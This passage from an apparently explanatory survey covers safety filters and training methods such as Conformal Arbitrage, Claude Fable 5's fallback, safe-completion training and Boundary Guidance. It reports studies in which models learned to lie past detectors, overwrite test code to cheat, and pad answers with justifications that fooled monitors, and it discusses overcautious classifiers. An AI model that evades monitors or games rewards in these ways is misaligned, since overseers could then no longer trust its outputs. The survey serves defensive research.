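The best version of LARA draws 20 answers and shows the one with the highest score. Separate reward and cost models rated this version more helpful than SafeDPO, a form of DPO adapted for safety, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, LARA was roughly level with SafeDPO, and Safe RLHF again came first.

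The GPT-4o-mini results raise a doubt about the calibration. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings barely changed whether λ was zero, the calibrated value or higher. The researchers attribute this to the judge, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini may have been rating general quality in both cases. Alternatively, the penalty may have changed the cost model's scores without much changing how harmful the answers were.

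Chittepu and colleagues report average reward and cost, but no safety rate or generation time. Each request requires generating 20 complete answers, which a server can do in parallel, and scoring each for reward and cost. LARA doesn't change the language model's weights, but it needs trained reward and cost models, as Safe RLHF does. The tested models had been fine-tuned only to follow instructions, so the results show how well selection can replace safety training, not how much it would improve a safety-tuned model.

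### Passing the request to another model

A system can also hand a difficult case to a more cautious model. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives a rule for deciding when to do this. A "Primary" model scores the available answers for helpfulness, from 0 to 1. If the top-scoring answer outscores every other by more than a threshold t, the user gets that answer. Otherwise a "Guardian", which can be a model or a person, chooses among the answers that score within t of the top score.

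Suppose the threshold is 0.62. If the Primary scores two answers 0.9 and 0.5, the gap is 0.4 and the Guardian decides. If it scores them 0.95 and 0.2, the gap is 0.75 and the first answer goes to the user.

The operator chooses a limit α on the average loss, which measures how much worse the best remaining option is than the Guardian's preferred answer. With n calibration examples, an average loss of $\hat R(t)$ on them and a largest possible loss of B, the method picks the smallest threshold that satisfies

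$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(t)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The expected loss on a new request is then at most α, however the models compute their scores. Like Pona and colleagues' guarantee, this one holds only if new requests resemble the calibration examples. The loss is also measured by the Guardian's scores, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the Guardian doesn't detect.

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on 3,552 prompts, each with two stored answers, selected so that the more helpful answer was the less safe one. The Primary was GPT-4.1. The table gives averages over 30 trials. "Excess severity" is how much worse the chosen answer was than the safer one on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

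| Policy | More helpful answer chosen | Excess severity | Guardian used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| α = 0.60 | 47.5% | 0.571 | 19.0% |
| α = 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| α = 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |

Average severity stayed below the limit each time. At α = 0.30, the rule chose the more helpful answer 3.7 percentage points more often than random routing would at the same severity. Most of the fall in severity therefore came from using the Guardian often rather than from choosing the right cases for it. The Guardian was perfect because it picked the answer that human annotators had labelled less severe.

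The rule is poorly suited to very serious harms. The system consults the Guardian when the answers are almost equally helpful, because choosing the safer one then sacrifices little helpfulness. So a dangerous answer that is far more helpful than the safe one reaches the user without the Guardian checking it. The method also needs a list of answers to choose from, and Overman and Bayati say that free-form text would require a different measure of loss.

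### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic uses this kind of hand-off in a commercial product, but a filter triggers it and the second model is weaker. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (9 June 2026), classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When they flag a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the system notifies the user.

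According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the reasoning for this design is that Opus 4.8 can't complete the high-risk requests. In the formula, k is low because the harm depends on the stronger model's skill, and r is high because most harmless questions don't need that skill. The same fallback would do little against abusive text, which a weaker model can write just as well.

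In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions fell back from Fable to Opus. If an Opus answer keeps 80% of the value of a Fable answer, and all sessions are equally valuable, falling back in 5% of sessions loses about 1% of the total value, while refusing in them would lose 5%. The upper limit of 5% is 100 times the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's earlier weapons filter. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because the first is a share of sessions and the second a share of traffic, and the newer classifiers cover many more subjects.

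Anthropic says it deliberately made the classifiers overcautious so it could release the model quickly and safely. It argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

The average rate is low, but rates differ greatly between users. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a later help page that also covers Fable 5.1, still advises against using either model for professional biology research or drug development. A biologist may therefore lose close to 20% of the value of every answer, rather than 1% overall. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving vetted organisations access to Mythos 5,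 the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

The help page also lists drawbacks that the value of the replacement answer doesn't reflect. The classifiers check files and search results as well as the user's message, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. Opus has its own filters and may block the request too. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when Fable has produced no output. Users can turn off automatic switching, and developers who use the API have to turn it on.

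Telling users about the switch also matters, because someone who doesn't know about a restriction may trust a worse answer and has no reason to look elsewhere. For that person, r could be negative, because an open refusal would have been more useful. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reports that one restriction was originally invisible and that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic apologised and made it visible.

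The rate of false alarms has changed since launch. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government directive. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that might flag more harmless requests. Anthropic later said that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

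Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that critics of the fallback wrongly compare it with unrestricted access to the stronger model, when without the filter users would have had Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. Anthropic's record supports this, since it had released the previous model of this class only to selected organisations until it had stronger safeguards. Where a developer would otherwise withhold a model, all the extra help the model gives should count as a benefit of the filter. That benefit can outweigh a false-block rate that would look unacceptable in a comparison with the unfiltered model.

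### Teaching the model to give the allowed part

A model can also learn to leave out the dangerous part of its own answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. It gave a full calculation when a user asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework material, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

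Safe-completion training begins with SFT on three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly, gives general guidance without operational detail when the content is restricted, and refuses with an explanation and alternatives when it can't safely help. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

$$h\cdot s,$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. Offering a useful alternative counts towards h, so a response can earn a high reward without doing what the user asked.

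This scoring resembles the CoSA-Score, but a severe violation earns zero instead of a negative score. If a refusal also earned zero, the model would lose nothing by risking an unsafe answer. The reward for a useful partial answer makes caution worthwhile. For example, if a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a certainly safe partial answer has 0.6, the partial answer earns more on average when the full answer has more than a 40% chance of scoring zero for safety.

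The researchers trained two models that differed only in whether they learned to refuse or to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could have a harmless or harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests. Among safe responses to malicious requests, those from the safe-completion model scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, where a bare refusal scores 1.

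People who compared the two models on requests related to illegal activity broadly agreed. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer responses that they considered clearly unsafe. They found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many ways besides safety training, but the controlled pair showed the same general shift.

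Safe-completion training weakens the case for a separate filter that refuses. In the human ratings, the share of unsafe answers fell from 13% to 10%. If U falls in the same proportion and nothing else changes, a given filter's break-even λ rises by about 30%. An increase in S would raise it further, and so would a drop in severity, because the operator would then weight the remaining unsafe answers less. Partial answers may also be hard for a filter to classify, since a careful overview of a dangerous subject shares much of its vocabulary with a harmful answer.

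There is still a case for filtering the most dangerous subjects, where λ is very high. When such a filter flags a response, the system could ask the model for a general answer without the operational detail, which would preserve much of the help and little of the harm. But the model would then have to follow a rule that it may have just broken, so the filter should check the second answer too.

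## Training a model for the filter it will face

Safe-completion training, like most safety training, is designed as if the model would run without a filter. Ball and Haupt argue that a model trained this way can work badly with its filter. A model that has learned to get past a filter may write answers that score just below the filter's threshold, where the filter makes most of its mistakes.

### Why borderline answers are costly

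A filter might block any answer with an estimated chance of harm of 50% or more. If a developer rewards a model whenever its answer passes this filter, an answer with a 49% chance of harm gets the same reward as one with a 1% chance. Training usually also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour, so it favours changing answers only enough to pass the filter.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, saw something like this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards that favoured lies a detector had missed. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies. Nearly all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught those higher-scoring lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

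An invented example shows why borderline answers are a problem for a filter. In it, the filter's scores are accurate probabilities that an answer is unsafe, so 40% of the answers it scores at 0.4 are unsafe, and all answers are equally helpful. Two models each write 1,000 answers. The first writes 800 that score 0.05, 100 that score 0.4 and 100 that score 0.6. The second writes 900 that score 0.05 and 100 that score 0.95. Both models write 140 unsafe answers and 860 safe ones.

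| | First model | Second model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe answers blocked | 60 (43%) | 95 (68%) |
| Safe answers blocked | 40 (4.7%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| Score at λ = 1, no filter | 720 | 720 |
| Score at λ = 1, with filter | 740 | 810 |

The same filter adds 20 points to the first model's score and 90 to the second's, although both models give the same numbers of safe and unsafe answers.

### The theorem

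Ball and Haupt's theorem generalises this. Let t be the probability that an answer is unsafe, A(t) the expected value of showing it and B(t) the expected value of blocking it. The theorem assumes that A falls as t rises, because showing a riskier answer is worse, and that B rises, because a block is less likely to be a mistake. The best threshold τ is the point where the two are equal. With that threshold, the system's utility is

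$$V(t)=\max\{A(t),B(t)\},$$

and V is lowest at τ.

No answer has a lower expected value than one at the threshold τ, where A(τ) = B(τ) = V(τ). If t is below τ, the system shows the answer, and A(t) ≥ A(τ) because A is decreasing. If t is above τ, the system blocks the answer, and B(t) ≥ B(τ) because B is increasing.

In the simplest version, showing an answer is worth $\bar u - t$, where $\bar u$ is its value to the user, and blocking it is worth −κ(1 − t), where κ is the penalty for blocking a safe answer. If $\bar u$ and κ are both 0.5, the best threshold is t = 2/3. The system's utility is then 0.5 for a certainly safe answer, about −0.17 at the threshold, and 0 for a certainly unsafe answer.

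Under the theorem, a clearly unsafe answer looks better than a borderline one only because of an extra penalty for blocking safe answers. In the combined score for the invented example, every refusal scores 0, so B is flat and a clearly unsafe answer scores no higher than a borderline one that the filter blocks. The second model's 70-point lead comes entirely from the 100 answers whose scores are 0.05 instead of 0.4. If the other 100 had also moved to 0.05, the combined score would have been 900 and the filter would have had nothing to block.

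### Boundary Guidance

Ball and Haupt turned the theorem into a training method called Boundary Guidance. Its reward for an answer y to a request x is

$$R(x,y)=u(x,y)+|t(x,y)-0.5|,$$

where u is a reward model's estimate of helpfulness and t is the filter's estimate of the probability of harm. If two answers both have a helpfulness of 0.6, a borderline one with t = 0.45 earns 0.65 and a clear one with t = 0.02 earns 1.08. An answer with t = 0.98 also earns 1.08, even though the filter would block it and the user would get none of the help.

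The researchers trained four instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 7,880 prompts. About half the prompts were jailbreaks, 3,000 were ordinary instructions and 880 were harmful questions. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. Llama Guard 2 supplied t during training and, in the tests, filtered the answers of both the original and the trained models.

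GPT-4.1 judged the results on about 1,000 new prompts. Each cell below shows helpfulness, from 1 to 4, followed by harmfulness, from 0 to 3. The last two columns show models trained on only one part of the reward.

| Model | Original | Boundary Guidance | Filter part only | Helpfulness part only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.38 / 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.76 / 0.03 |
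| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.65 / 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.79 / 0.05 |

Boundary Guidance made all four models less harmful. Helpfulness rose slightly for three of them. It fell slightly for the largest model, but the decrease was not statistically significant.

It is much less clear that avoiding the threshold caused the improvement. Training on helpfulness alone made the three Qwen models about as safe as Boundary Guidance did, perhaps because the reward model had learned from people who preferred safe answers. Only Gemma clearly needed the filter's signal. The filter part of the reward ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the researchers did not rescale the reward model's scores, so helpfulness may have dominated the total reward.

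The averages also don't show a trade-off on openly harmful questions, where Boundary Guidance cut the 14B model's harmfulness from 0.33 to 0.07 but lowered its helpfulness from 2.89 to 2.56. Some of the lost helpfulness was presumably help with harmful requests, which the model shouldn't give anyway.

The results also depended on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the models trained on the filter's signal alone, all four were still less harmful, but only the largest was more helpful. The other three lost between 0.20 and 0.84 points of helpfulness. The researchers trained each model once. They also limited training answers to 96 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about harm that appears late in a long answer.

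### Where the method failed

When the smallest model was trained on the filter's signal alone, it learned to refuse nearly everything, which reduced its helpfulness from 2.13 to 1.40. A refusal is clearly safe, so it earns almost the maximum from the filter's part of the reward. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model favours a useful answer. Training with weaker filters also reduced helpfulness.

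A third failed attempt used a reward that depended on how the filter classified the prompt. If the filter classified the prompt as safe, the model received a higher reward for clearly safe answers. If the filter classified it as unsafe, the model received a higher reward for clearly unsafe answers, which should have been easier to block. Helpfulness fell by 0.22 to 0.25 points for all four models. Harmfulness rose for three models and stayed the same for the smallest.

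The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's answers, up from 33. But the model also wrote many more harmful answers than before, and the filter still missed some. One that got through contained tips for cheating on a mathematics exam, along with a statement that cheating is wrong. These missed answers support the objection to treating clearly unsafe answers as a good outcome. A refusal by the model is at least as useful as one by the filter, and it doesn't depend on the filter working.

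### Answers the filter is confidently wrong about

Boundary Guidance gives a harmful answer that the filter wrongly scores at 0.02 the same reward as a harmless answer with that score. A model might therefore learn to write harmful answers that the filter misses. In the invented example, suppose training lowered the scores of the 100 answers at 0.6 to 0.05 without making them any safer. The reward would rise, but the filter would pass all 60 unsafe answers it used to catch.

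Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method relies on filters being more accurate far from the threshold. They argue that recent filters, such as Constitutional Classifiers, can be very effective, but concede that even a confident filter might not be accurate enough in very high-stakes settings. Their results are somewhat reassuring because GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, also rated the trained models as less harmful.

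Cundy and Gleave show how badly this can go. Their set-up rewarded a truthful answer with 1 point, an undetected lie with 2 and a detected lie with −1. If the detector caught a fixed share c of lies, the average lie would earn

$$2(1-c)-c=2-3c,$$

and lying would pay only if c were below one third. In fact, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in most of their answers even when the detector caught almost 70% of the lies in the original data. Those models must have learned which lies the detector missed.

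Models generally became honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, or when training strongly penalized moving away from an honest original model. DPO also kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. It trains on answers written in advance, so the model can't try many versions of a lie during training and repeat the ones that get past the detector.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for harmful content. Jev is a commercial classifier that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. In the paper, a "confident miss" is a harmful answer that Jev passes with at least 93% confidence. Before training, 30 of the 267 harmful answers in a human-labelled test set were confident misses, while Jev never confidently flagged a harmless one.

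They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using one minus Jev's probability of harm as the reward for answers to harmful prompts. A second classifier, Qwen3Guard, was used to measure the remaining harm. Confident misses became less common in all 11 training runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. But in most runs, these misses made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training was faster at removing harm that Jev could detect than harm it couldn't.

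A pass/fail reward did worse. Llama earned 1 for any answer with less than a 50% probability of harm and 0 otherwise, and confident misses became significantly more common in both runs. This supports Ball and Haupt's criticism of training a model merely to pass. However, the harm moved to answers that Jev classified with high confidence, not to answers near the threshold, so a method that only keeps answers away from the threshold would not prevent it.

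A multi-stage filter offers little protection here, because confident misses never reach the second stage, which might well pass them anyway. When the researchers showed other language models 10 confident misses that people had labelled harmful, no model caught more than one.

### How training changes a filter's accuracy

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), looks at why filters lose accuracy during training. It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the intended task. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B could pass a programming test by overwriting the code that ran it. When an activation probe or a language-model judge flagged an answer, the researchers penalised it, but the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

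Simulated monitors that made errors at random, with 70% or 90% accuracy, worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors leave no pattern for a model to learn, but the real judge was more likely to pass cheating when text around the code explained or justified it. The share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it.

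A judge's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicted its accuracy during training. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed test, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy as the model adapted.

Strong penalties suppressed cheating better than weak ones, but they also strengthened the incentive to evade the monitor. With the strongest penalties, 40% of the runs produced models that got good probe scores by giving only wrong answers. The smallest Boundary Guidance model failed similarly by learning to refuse nearly everything.

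For probes, dropping flagged answers from training was safer than penalising them. It stopped the model from changing its internal states to fool the probe, though the model could still learn forms of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Combining this with a stricter threshold and easier problems reduced flattery of users in a medical chat task to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The same approach with a probe barely reduced invented facts in a biography task. Harmful requests may give a model less incentive to cheat than these tasks, which were built to reward cheating, but a helpfulness reward creates a similar incentive whenever the harmful answer is the more helpful one.

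### Training the filter as well

If the filter stays fixed, the model can keep adapting to the filter's mistakes, so a developer can instead train the two together. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this way. One copy answers the user. The other labels the answer as unsafe, needlessly cautious or satisfactory and, if the answer needs fixing, writes advice for the first copy to use in revising it.

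The answering model earns 1 for a response that is both safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main reward for the advising model is the improvement that its advice produces,

$$R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}},$$

and it earns this only if its labels are correct. Both models therefore gain from a better final answer, and neither gains from fooling the other. They could still learn to exploit the language-model judge that supplies the labels.

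The next table gives averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless but sensitive requests. "Trained alone" means the answering model was trained with the same reward but without an adviser.

| System | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with Llama Guard 4 | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
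| Model trained alone, with Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Only the adviser trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Both trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training both models gave the lowest rates of successful attacks and refused harmless requests. Even when the researchers gave the original model a standard instruction based on the true label, 7.0% of attacks succeeded and it refused 16.6% of harmless requests. The original model seems to have needed specific advice to change whether it refused. Training reduced the share of ordinary requests on which the adviser intervened from 42.6% to 6.7%.

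The filter's scores also need to distinguish degrees of risk to be useful for training. Jiang and colleagues point out that ordinary guards tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Such a guard gives a slightly risky answer almost the same reward as a very safe one, so the model gets little information about how to improve. |t − 0.5| would also be close to its maximum for most answers, which might help explain why the filter's signal added so little to Boundary Guidance.

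Their solution is to train a single model as both classifier and reward model. It learns from labelled answers and from pairs of written rules that differ only in strictness. The pairs teach it to distinguish mild violations from severe ones. They kept a pair only if a statistical test showed that the stricter rule flagged nearly everything the more lenient one did.

Another approach is to look for the filter's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a "Hacker" model searches for answers that exploit a fixed reward model, while an "Auditor" learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal states. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress other kinds.

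### Break-even when the rates can change

Even ordinary training can change the catch rate c and the false-block rate b, which the break-even condition treats as fixed. In the previous table, Llama Guard 4 caught about 66% of the original model's harmful answers and 57% of the trained model's, while its false-block rate rose from 5.5% to 6.9%.

With equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, and equally helpful answers, the guard breaks even at a λ of about 0.23 for the original model and 0.91 for the trained one. If c and b had stayed the same, the trained model's break-even λ would have been about 0.63.

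When a developer trains the model with the filter in mind, changing these rates is part of the aim. If θ stands for the model's weights, the score to maximise is

$$(1-b_\theta)S_\theta-\lambda(1-c_\theta)U_\theta.$$

Boundary Guidance is meant to lower b and raise c by making answers easier to classify, but a model that learns which unsafe answers the filter misses lowers c instead. Training also changes safe help S and unsafe help U, so it is more useful to compare complete systems, such as a model trained for the filter and running behind it, with the best model available without a filter.

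Training for a filter also makes the filter harder to remove or replace. In the invented example, switching the filter off would release the 95 clearly unsafe answers that the second model writes. After updating the filter, the operator has to measure b and c again. Part of this can be done cheaply by rescoring stored answers. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 answers with a new version of Jev for $0.14 and found 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old version. They also recommend repeating the training test, because stored answers can't show how a model will adapt to the new version.

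The labels for these measurements should come from a judge that was not used in training, but a different language model may not be independent enough. In tests by Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B learned to evade one judge, whose accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges that the model had never trained against also fell, by 30% to 34%. An operator therefore needs people to check a sample of the answers that the filter passes with high confidence, because a model trained for the filter will produce those answers most often.
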